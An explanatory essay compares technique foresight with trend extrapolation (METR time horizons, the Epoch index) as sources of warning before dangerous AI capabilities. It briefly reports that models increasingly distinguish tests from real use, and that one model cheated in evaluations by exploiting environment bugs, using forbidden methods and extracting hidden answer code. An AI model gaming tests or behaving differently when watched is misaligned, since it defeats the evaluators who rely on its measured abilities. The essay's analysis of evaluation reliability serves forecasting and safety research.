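# Which kind of predictability gives usable warning time before dangerous AI capabilities

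## What makes a warning usable, and where warnings come from

Some abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do serious harm, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into computer networks. Companies and governments want protective measures in place before such abilities arrive, but many of those measures take a long time to build. People can foresee an ability by recognising a technique that is going to work, without knowing when, or by extending a measured trend to a date, without knowing which technique will sustain the trend. These two kinds of foresight may leave different amounts of time to act.

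If a safeguard takes 18 months from the decision to build it until it works, the people building it need to know what it has to stop at least 18 months before anyone can do the damage. They don't need an exact arrival date. The 18-month figure is realistic. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a draft American law, the SAFE AI Act, that would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost at once. Most of its other measures would start only after 18 months, and Congress would have to pass it first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years, which is too long for anyone who begins after the capability has arrived.

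### Time to act

Warning time (W) is the time between a credible signal that a capability is coming and the moment the capability can cause harm. A warning is usable if W is at least as long as the time needed to put the protective measure in place (L), and if decision-makers believe the warning enough to act on it.

It is hard to say exactly when harm becomes possible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says a model that can help design pathogens is dangerous as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. But it also acknowledges that practical barriers to misuse help determine whether a new ability really favours attackers. A cautious planner would assume that warning time ends when the ability exists, and would not count on any further delay.

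L has to include the time spent deciding. One principle in *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a study of warning in the US intelligence services, is that decision-makers need time both to make a decision and to carry it out. If an agency takes five months to decide on a safeguard that takes 18 months to put in place, L is 23 months. Some of the deciding can be done beforehand, and each month this saves is worth as much as an extra month of warning. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, want states to settle who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise, well before a dangerous capability arrives.

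Whether a warning is usable therefore depends on the measure being considered. Three months' notice would be plenty for an emergency halting order but nearly useless for an 18-month construction job.

### Being believed

Before Russia invaded Ukraine, the director of the CIA flew to Moscow to deliver a warning in person, and the US government declassified intelligence unusually quickly. The warning was correct, but the policy response still fell short of it, according to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*. George and Holl (1997) had already named this gap in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*. Specialists in preventive diplomacy agree that prevention has no chance without early warning.

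Warnings are hard to use partly because early signals are ambiguous. Proctor reproduces a model from a US military warning handbook in which the options for prevention shrink as a threat becomes more likely and less ambiguous, so the evidence becomes convincing at about the time the options run out. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2025) therefore calls unambiguous warning an inadequate basis for planning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI version as an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

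For a single decision, acting on a faint signal can be justified. Suppose a safeguard costs C and would avert a loss H if the danger came. Starting early is worthwhile, on average, when the probability of the danger exceeds C/H. If the loss is 20 times the cost, that threshold is 5%, and a planner who acts on 5% signals will be wrong about 19 times in 20. Each of those decisions may be sensible, but an official who has funded safeguards after six false alarms may refuse to do so after the next warning.

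Intelligence scholars disagree about how much false alarms matter. Some of those Proctor reviews hold that people forgive a false alarm more readily than a missed attack, while others warn that repeated alarms dull the reactions of analysts and policymakers. Kolb and Conitzer (2020), in *Crying about a strategic wolf*, model this problem formally. In each period, an expert receives an imperfect private signal about whether an adversary could attack. The expert wants to warn listeners but also wants them to believe the next warning. The adversary can damage the expert's credibility by delaying the attack, although the prospect of such delays also makes the expert less tempted to exaggerate. The expert's need to ration alarms applies to AI forecasting too, but the adversary's delays fit poorly, because nobody holds back an AI breakthrough to discredit forecasters.

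How many false alarms people will tolerate depends heavily on how much harm each one does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends planning security measures for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would do far more harm than building test facilities too soon. That argument is persuasive for test facilities, where acting too early does little harm. It is much less persuasive for restrictions on what people may publish or use, which may require a much stronger signal. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they took heavy-handed action against speculative risks whose probability nobody has quantified.

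### Two kinds of forecast

Technique foresight is a qualitative forecast, with no firm date, that a certain method will work and have particular effects. In an example from outside AI, Mosca (2015) warned in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that quantum computers will break the public-key cryptography used across the internet, and that organisations need to move to systems these computers cannot break. The forecast identifies the method, the target and the remedy, and its reasoning holds whether a large enough quantum computer is ten years away or forty.

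Some people can use such a forecast to decide when to start, even if it gives no date. Mosca noted that systems meant to keep data confidential for a long time should migrate sooner, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted records now and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. If the records have to stay secret for ten years and the migration takes five, it must begin 15 years before such a computer exists. Anyone who thinks one is plausible within 15 years already has a reason to begin.

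The technique that forces people to act may also not be the one they foresaw. Hashim and colleagues report that disclosures by the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the US National Security Agency, in December 2026, to urge immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards.

Trend extrapolation extends a measured series to forecast when it will reach a given level. For example, if a region has 100 patients in intensive care during an epidemic, and that number doubles every week, its 800 intensive care beds will be full in three weeks. An administrator can work this out without knowing how the disease spreads, and she can start finding more beds the same afternoon. But the calculation doesn't help her choose between masks, closing schools and clean water, because that choice depends on how the disease spreads.

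Even with years of warning, planners can prepare badly if they misjudge how a threat will work. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's register of risks from 2008 to 2020, so the country had long known that a pandemic might come. But it prepared for the wrong disease, and its plans did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which was characteristic of COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues blame that omission for an ineffective response.

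Someone who foresees a technique has a fair idea of what to defend against but must guess when to start. Extending a trend gives a date, but the forecaster still has to guess exactly what will arrive then.

### Measuring what is already there

A third source of warning is direct measurement, in which testers find out what a system can do now instead of forecasting what it will do. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with "predict-then-act" planning, in which a government ranks risks by likelihood and impact and prepares for the worst of them. Some AI developers have instead adopted if-then commitments. If a system reaches a capability threshold, which is a described level of ability, then the policy calls for stronger safeguards and specifies what they are and who must act. A tripwire is a test result that triggers this response, whenever it occurs.

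With a tripwire, people don't have to agree on dates, but it can trigger too late. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, illustrated the problem to Narayanan with a hypothetical trial in which researchers give ordinary high-school students an AI system and find that it can talk them through making smallpox. If this were the first such trial, the measurement would be accurate but would give no warning time.

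Narayanan replies in Cotra and Narayanan that testers should measure how close systems are getting to a dangerous ability, so that the response can be gradual. He thinks that if no early warning comes, the most likely reason will be too little of the right kind of measurement. This advice is sound, but it assumes that the ability grows in steps small enough for successive tests to catch, which Cotra doubts. It also assumes that the tests can be trusted. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

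### An 18-month safeguard and four doublings

The AI systems are mostly language models, programs that developers train on large amounts of text and that now also write software and operate other programs. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Forecasters also use broader measures to follow progress over several years. One is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured in the hours a human expert would need. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. The doubling time is how long such a measure takes to double.

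A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Writing this out uses inference compute, the computing power needed to run a model rather than train it. Bengio and colleagues credit the extra computing power with especially large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Because the same model can do better with more inference compute, a test that allows only a little may understate what a determined user could get from the model.

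Suppose, for illustration, that a policy sets its capability threshold at 32-hour tasks and that the best model today manages two-hour tasks. The threshold is four doublings away, so models would reach it in 24 months if the doubling time is six months, and in 16 months if it is four. A safeguard that takes 18 months to prepare, if begun today, would be ready six months before the threshold is reached under the first estimate and two months after under the second. It would be ready in time only if the doubling time is at least four and a half months (18 divided by four). Forecasters working from a short and noisy series could easily disagree by more than the two months between these estimates, and in this example a difference of that size determines whether the warning is usable.

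Under the slower estimate, the six spare months have to cover any doubt and delay. If officials take seven months to believe the forecast, the safeguard will be late even though the forecast was right.

A tripwire does not solve the problem. To leave 18 months for building, testers would have to set it below the threshold by a distance that depends on the growth rate. If the doubling time is six months, the tripwire must be three doublings below the threshold, at four-hour tasks, which the model will reach in half a year. If the doubling time is four months, it must be four and a half doublings below, at tasks of about 85 minutes, which the model has already passed.

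A new technique could also change the growth rate partway. Suppose the doubling time is six months until someone finds a better training method, and three months after that. The model reaches the threshold in 12 months if the method arrives immediately, 18 months if it arrives after a year, and 24 months if it never arrives. A forecaster who looks only at the past series will predict 24 months. A researcher who is confident that the method will work has good reason to expect less, but without knowing when it will arrive, cannot tell whether the safeguard has 12 months or nearly 24.

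## The case for extending trends to a date

The main argument for extrapolation is that budgets, recruitment and test schedules are all planned around dates. Planners can use a forecast date directly, even if it has wide error bars.

The Keeling Curve, the long record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, gave climate policymakers a rising trend to plan around. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that Jacob Steinhardt has suggested that the best-known chart of AI progress could play the same role. That chart, made by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, plots the models' time horizons against their release dates.

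### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, to measure how long a task is, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. About four people typically try each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian, but for 29% of the 228 tasks METR could not get valid times and used an expert's value instead. The people timed know no more about the project than a new hire would, so an experienced member of staff may finish a "two-hour task" in much less than two hours.

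Next, the AI model attempts every task, usually six times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve for how the model's chance of success, p, falls as the task length, t, grows:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the task length t at which log2(t) = α/β.

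For example, a model might succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. Eight hours is four doublings of half an hour, and the odds fall by a factor of 16, so they halve each time task length doubles. The odds are even at two hours, which is the model's 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon is half an hour.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may solve some two-hour tasks every time and never solve others. METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

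The last step is to plot each model's horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against its release date. If the points lie near a straight line, growth is exponential, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. METR tried linear and hyperbolic curves on models from 2019 to March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better. The earlier steps don't force this result because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons.

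### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

METR's tasks are mostly software work, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on many benchmarks of varying difficulty. Epoch AI builds the index on item-response theory, a family of statistical methods that can compare people who have sat different exams. These methods estimate each test's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together, from all the results.

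A simplified example with two benchmarks shows how to compare models that have no test in common. Model A takes only the easy benchmark and scores 50%. Model B takes both and scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. The log-odds of an 88% score are about 2 and the log-odds of a 50% score are 0, so the hard benchmark is two units harder than the easy one, and B is two units more capable than A. Model C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 88%, which puts it two units above B and therefore four units above A.

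Epoch AI scores models on a scale that sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. It puts Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen in a straight line by about 14 points a year. At that rate, it would reach 170 a little over six months after it reached 162.5.

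But a planner cannot tell from the number 170 what such a model could do. Nguyen and Fithian observe that Epoch can combine so many benchmarks because it does not tie the scale to anything outside them, which also makes the index harder to interpret. A planner can at least picture METR's measure, hours of human work.

### From a trend to a date

If the best current model has a horizon H0, the level that matters is H\*, and the horizon doubles every d days, then the time until models reach H\* is

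t = d × log2(H\*/H0).

METR's January 2026 estimates (version 1.1) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, at 320 minutes, a little over five hours. If someone sets the level of concern at 160-hour tasks, about four weeks of full-time work, the horizon has to grow from about 5 hours to 160, a factor of 32. The base-2 logarithm of 32 is 5, so five doublings remain.

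How long five doublings take depends on which part of the series the forecaster extends. METR gives doubling times for three periods:

| Models included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Five doublings, version 1.1 | Date, counting from late November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 982 days | August 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 654 days | September 2027 |
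| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 443 days | February 2027 |

A safeguard that takes 18 months to build, started on the day Opus 4.5 came out, would be ready in late May 2027. That would be more than a year early if capabilities grow at the long-run rate, about three and a half months early at the post-2023 rate, and about three and a half months late at the post-2024 rate.

The differences between the two versions come mainly from the tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The trend line became steeper because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, early in the period, fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5, late in the period, rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

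The date also depends on where the danger level is set, but a large disagreement about the level can produce a fairly small disagreement about the date, which is one of the better arguments for the method. Suppose experts can agree only that danger begins somewhere between 80 and 320 hours, a fourfold range, or two doublings. At the post-2023 rate, models reach 80 hours after 523 days and 320 hours after 785, so this uncertainty adds about 262 days to the range of dates. At the long-run rate, it adds 393 days.

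The other two inputs are about as uncertain. METR's confidence interval for the post-2023 doubling time is 107 to 161 days, so a date five doublings away varies by 270 days across that range. Its interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon is 170 to 729 minutes, which shifts the date by up to another 275 days, although a forecaster can reduce this by starting from the fitted line instead of a single model's score.

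These intervals do not cover every doubt about the human times. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and a 10% change would move a date five doublings away by about 65 days. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or 157 days. Such an error would cancel out if the danger level came from the same tests, but not if it were defined in real working hours.

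The formula also assumes that d stays constant, which may already be false. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic that found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If a doubling time of 130.8 days halved, five doublings would take 327 days instead of 654. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, the five would take 536 days. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so the evidence for the acceleration is hard to assess from outside.

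### How past forecasts turned out

The best test of extrapolation is how accurate past forecasts have been. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results. In the table, a second starting score shows the effect of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

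| Benchmark | Starting score (after o3) | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

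For a year-ahead forecast in a fast-moving field, two near-exact medians and two moderate misses is a good record. The worst miss was on Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low, and of the benchmarks listed, Cybench bears most directly on a dangerous ability. Epoch read the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave and suggested two causes. Some respondents had reasoned from how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. Others had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores in hacking. The first cause counts in favour of extrapolation, since those forecasters had not tried it. The second matters because a public series includes only the results that companies and testers choose to publish.

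Extending a trend did not always help. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents a starting figure that was several months old, but Epoch calculates that the forecast would still have been too low with a corrected one. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year, whereas respondents typically expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the corrected starting figure.

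In one case, a simple trend did better than an argument about technique. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls seeing reasonable arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. On that view, models might have reached an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 was released that month, and METR's version 1.1 estimate of its horizon is about three and a half hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump.

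Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had the opposite experience. On 14 January 2026 she forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. Because recent progress seemed faster, she raised her median to 24 hours and set her 80th percentile at 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, half her year-end median. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra stresses that this estimate is noisy, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model could solve 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and she raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

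METR published its next large set of measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low by about three-quarters of a doubling, or about three months of progress. Her March revision looks too high, although the year is not over.

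A mechanical forecast would have been more accurate than either. Starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours, the post-2023 doubling time of 130.8 days gives about 42 hours at the end of 2026, while the long-run rate gives about 21. METR published the faster figure two weeks after Cotra made her forecast. The comparison is rough because the November suite contains new tasks, but it suggests that her most important judgment was which part of the series to extend.

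Growth in AI time horizons didn't slow once they passed an hour or so, which eases the worry that the faster rate was just an illusion. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models made the easier gain between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the rapid growth in those years may have been an illusion. If that were the whole explanation, growth should have slowed afterwards.

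A forecast from a less familiar series failed badly. *Think Fast* measured time horizons for models that must answer without writing out any reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, it predicted that these horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. A level that the trend placed years away had probably arrived within months, with no sign of it in seven years of data. An agency that had scheduled its preparations by that trend would have had no usable warning.

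### When the tests run out

Testers can find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if they have tasks that it fails. Once it solves nearly every task, the fitted curve could cross 50% almost anywhere beyond the longest one. When Opus 4.6 reached this level, METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," according to Understanding AI.

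METR released version 1.1 in January 2026, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period through February, already calls the larger suite nearly saturated. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. More than six months passed before the November update added much longer tasks. At the post-2023 rate, horizons would have grown about 2.8-fold in that time.

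OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a different weakness in June. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the horizon depended almost entirely on what it did with these attempts:

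- If they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40.
- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
- If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours.

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, or about 600 days in the crossing-date formula at the post-2023 rate. The choice of scoring rule for cheating could therefore move the forecast by more than the 18 months it takes to build the safeguard.

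METR did not treat any of the three figures as robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in capabilities, and judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. This is consistent with the ECI, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1, slightly below Claude Fable 5. METR's judgment was reasonable, and it shows that a trend can be useful even when the latest measurement fails. But if analysts use the trend to decide which reading to believe, they cannot then count that reading as evidence that the trend continues, and they are more likely to dismiss a real jump as an error.

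### What a score implies about danger

Longer tests would not show what score is dangerous. METR lists several reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of any job. The tasks in its main suite are self-contained and can be scored by a program, whereas most work depends on other people and on knowledge of what happened before. METR also found that horizons in other fields grow along similar exponential trends but are at very different levels, so a planner worried about biology cannot simply take H0 from a chart of software tasks.

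Models do worse on tests of less tidy work. The November update included tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Epoch had a similar result when it gave six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, real tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

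Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap. He compares horizons that he infers from models' ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of the same models. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if internal work is the right yardstick, dates based on the benchmark are roughly 660 days too early at the post-2023 doubling rate. Naam also argues that the gap is widening. If so, no fixed correction would make the forecast accurate.

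That objection is strong against forecasts of when AI will replace researchers, but weaker for some kinds of misuse. A break-in to a computer network either succeeds or fails, much like a task in METR's suite, and an attacker who can try many times does not need 80% reliability. The model in the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of two hours and odds that halve with each doubling of task length, would still succeed at 5% of 38-hour tasks. Repeated attempts at the same task help less than they would if each had an independent 5% chance, because models tend to solve a given task either every time or never. But an attacker with many possible targets needs only one that the model can handle.

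The AI Digest survey also suggests that benchmarks do not always exaggerate what models can do. Its respondents gave a median probability of only 30% that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025. Epoch scored that question as a yes and said the forecasters had underestimated how much models could help non-experts. They had predicted most of the benchmark scores well, but that did not help them see what those scores would mean for biology.

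Someone therefore has to find H\* by other means, such as trials of what people can do with a model's help, before the formula can predict when a danger will arrive. If the best evidence puts H\* between 40 and 640 hours, that range covers four doublings, or 523 days at the post-2023 rate. That is almost as long as the safeguard takes to build, and models have already reached the lower end of the range.

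## The case for foreseeing the technique

An analyst can extend METR's chart to predict when models will reach a 160-hour time horizon without knowing what harm those models could do. Someone who understands how developers will produce the next advance may be able to work out beforehand what harm it could do, who will have the new ability, and which rules will stop working.

Suppose a researcher expects the next large gains to come from rewarding models for answers that a program can check. She can infer that the gains will be largest where checking is quick, as it is in mathematics, software and breaking into computers. They should be smaller in laboratory biology, where checking an answer may take weeks. She doesn't know what year the gains will come, but she has a reason to tell network defenders to prepare first.

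Who gets the ability also depends on the technique, which a chart of capabilities might not show. If the technique requires a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, only a handful of companies can use it, and a government can deal with each of them. But anyone who reads a description of a new way to run models they already have can use it, and a licensing rule for large developers won't cover most of those people.

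### Four steps, each of which can fail

A technique forecast usually starts from an earlier success in a simpler domain. The forecaster then identifies the mechanism behind that success, gives a reason it should transfer, and draws the consequence for policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, reasoned roughly this way in *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a fictional history of the following five years.

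Kokotajlo's precedent was the game-playing programs of the 2010s, which developers had trained with reinforcement learning to pursue a goal. Language models had broad knowledge but did not pursue any goal for long. Kokotajlo expected developers to put a language model inside a larger system and train the whole system on games that involve conversation, especially Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. He expected this to produce assistants that carry out tasks for their users by 2026. A regulator could have concluded from this forecast that checking what a model writes is no longer enough once it can spend money and send messages.

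The precedent may be simpler in the respect that matters. Unlike a game, most work has no fixed rules or unambiguous score, and a program can't easily practice it millions of times.

The mechanism may lack an ingredient it needs to work. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that extra inference compute did little for earlier language models, and that reinforcement learning made it more effective. A researcher who tried extra inference compute too early would have had good reason to drop it.

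Transfer can fail outright. Some other mammals hibernate, and in 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed human hibernation among 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016) recounts in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that a panel of experts later rated it among the worst forecasts on the list. Transfer can also succeed by a different route, as when developers used reinforcement learning to turn language models into agents but trained them mainly on mathematics, coding and web research rather than on games.

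Even a technique that works may not have the expected consequence. Nuclear explosives can dig holes, but the panel also rated the forecast of their use in mining and excavation among the worst.

If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the forecast has about a 41% chance of being right. At 70% per step, the chance is about 24%. Either figure is high enough to justify a cheap safeguard against a large loss, but too low for a government to base its whole policy on one forecast.

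### Grading the 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo wrote a future history of 2022, then one of 2023 that took the first as given, and continued year by year to 2026. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), written by a reader, picks out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judges 19 correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 wrong. (The post's total row misadds the last two figures as 8 and 6.) The share judged fully correct fell with distance, from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024.

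The grader spent about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition. They first had to decide which sentences counted as predictions, and they included the claim that hype would be building in 2022.

The three predictions that most impressed the grader were about quantities, not methods: that revenue would cover training costs within about a year, that the models of 2024 would not be substantially bigger, and that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10^25 operations. But Collier's (2026) interview with Kokotajlo, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, lists the model-size prediction among his misses, because companies did train some bigger models in 2024.

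The overall score also mixes two achievements, foreseeing a method and dating it. Separating them gives a different picture:

| Forecast | Year in the story | What happened | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers fine-tune text predictors into chatbots that people pay for | 2022 | ChatGPT came out in late 2022 | Right | Right |
| Models write notes to themselves before answering | Disappointing in 2024, fashionable in 2025 | The first reasoning models came out in September 2024 | Right | Too late by up to a year |
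| An AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | Cicero matched human players in late 2022, though they did not know it was an AI | Partly right | Too late by more than two years |
| Assistants do useful work after training on games | 2026 | They arrived in 2025 and 2026, after training on other tasks | Half right | Right |
| AI propaganda helps divide the internet into hostile territories | 2024 to 2026 | Little of this happened | Feasible but apparently little used | Wrong |

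When the story put real developments in the wrong year, it generally put them too late, so an agency that had planned around its dates would have started late. Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on a later scenario, gives another example in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025). The story had the US restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024, but the US did so in late 2022.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step would be, given the technology of 2021, and had been lucky with the exact years. He foresaw the order of events well: programs that predict text, then programs that write it, then chains of thought, then agents. His forecast combined this reasoning about technique with trends in model size from Ajeya Cotra's work. In a later comment on *What 2026 looks like*, he called the underlying trends and models the skeleton of the story.

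His wrong predictions in the interview were mostly about what people would build or buy. He had expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He had also expected assistants to play video games with their users. He now thinks he should have worked out the economics, because processing video is expensive and the feature would bring in little revenue.

The story's most important miss was about harm. Its main danger was AI propaganda, which Kokotajlo says he basically got wrong, although he allows that some of the effect may be hidden. The story includes no AI-assisted hacking or help with making pathogens, which are now central concerns of safety testers. A reader in August 2021 would have learned about long chains of thought three years before the first reasoning models, twice as long as it takes to build an 18-month safeguard, but would probably have spent that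 time building defences against propaganda.

Kokotajlo was much better at foreseeing how models would improve than what people would do with them. This counts against the strongest claim for foreseeing the technique, that it tells people what will be dangerous.

### Forecasts checked decades later

Kott and Perconti (2018) studied a larger sample in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts about the military technology of 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts, with at least four assessing each one. The scientists counted a technology as available if a system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use even experimentally, and they could give partial credit.

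The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about gathering, processing and disrupting information scored 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles scored 0.65.

These scores mainly measure whether forecasters foresaw the technology, not whether they dated it correctly. A system that appeared in 2003 counted as much as one that appeared in 2018. Fye and colleagues (2013), whose results Kott and Perconti summarise, tested dates. They allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length, so a 20-year forecast could be wrong by up to six years either way. Only 14% of forecasts for 11 years or more ahead passed, compared with 38% or 39% of shorter ones. The studies covered different forecasts, so the gap between 76% and 14% does not measure how much harder it is to predict dates. But we would expect such a gap if people can often foresee a technology but seldom predict when it will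 arrive.

Kott and Perconti's exclusions limit what their result can show about warning. They left out works with no clear target year, including a 1992 assessment they considered insightful and prescient, so they did not test purely undated forecasts. They also left out nuclear, chemical and biological warfare. They did not count technologies that nobody had forecast, though they acknowledge that missing a technology can be just as serious a failure.

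*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), written for the NATO Defense College, puts the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on how success is defined. The highest figure in the original study, 89%, includes forecasts that pointed to a promising line of research even if nobody had yet built the system. That measure is sensible for a research manager, but for someone deciding whether to build a defence by 2020, a weapon still in the laboratory that year was a false alarm.

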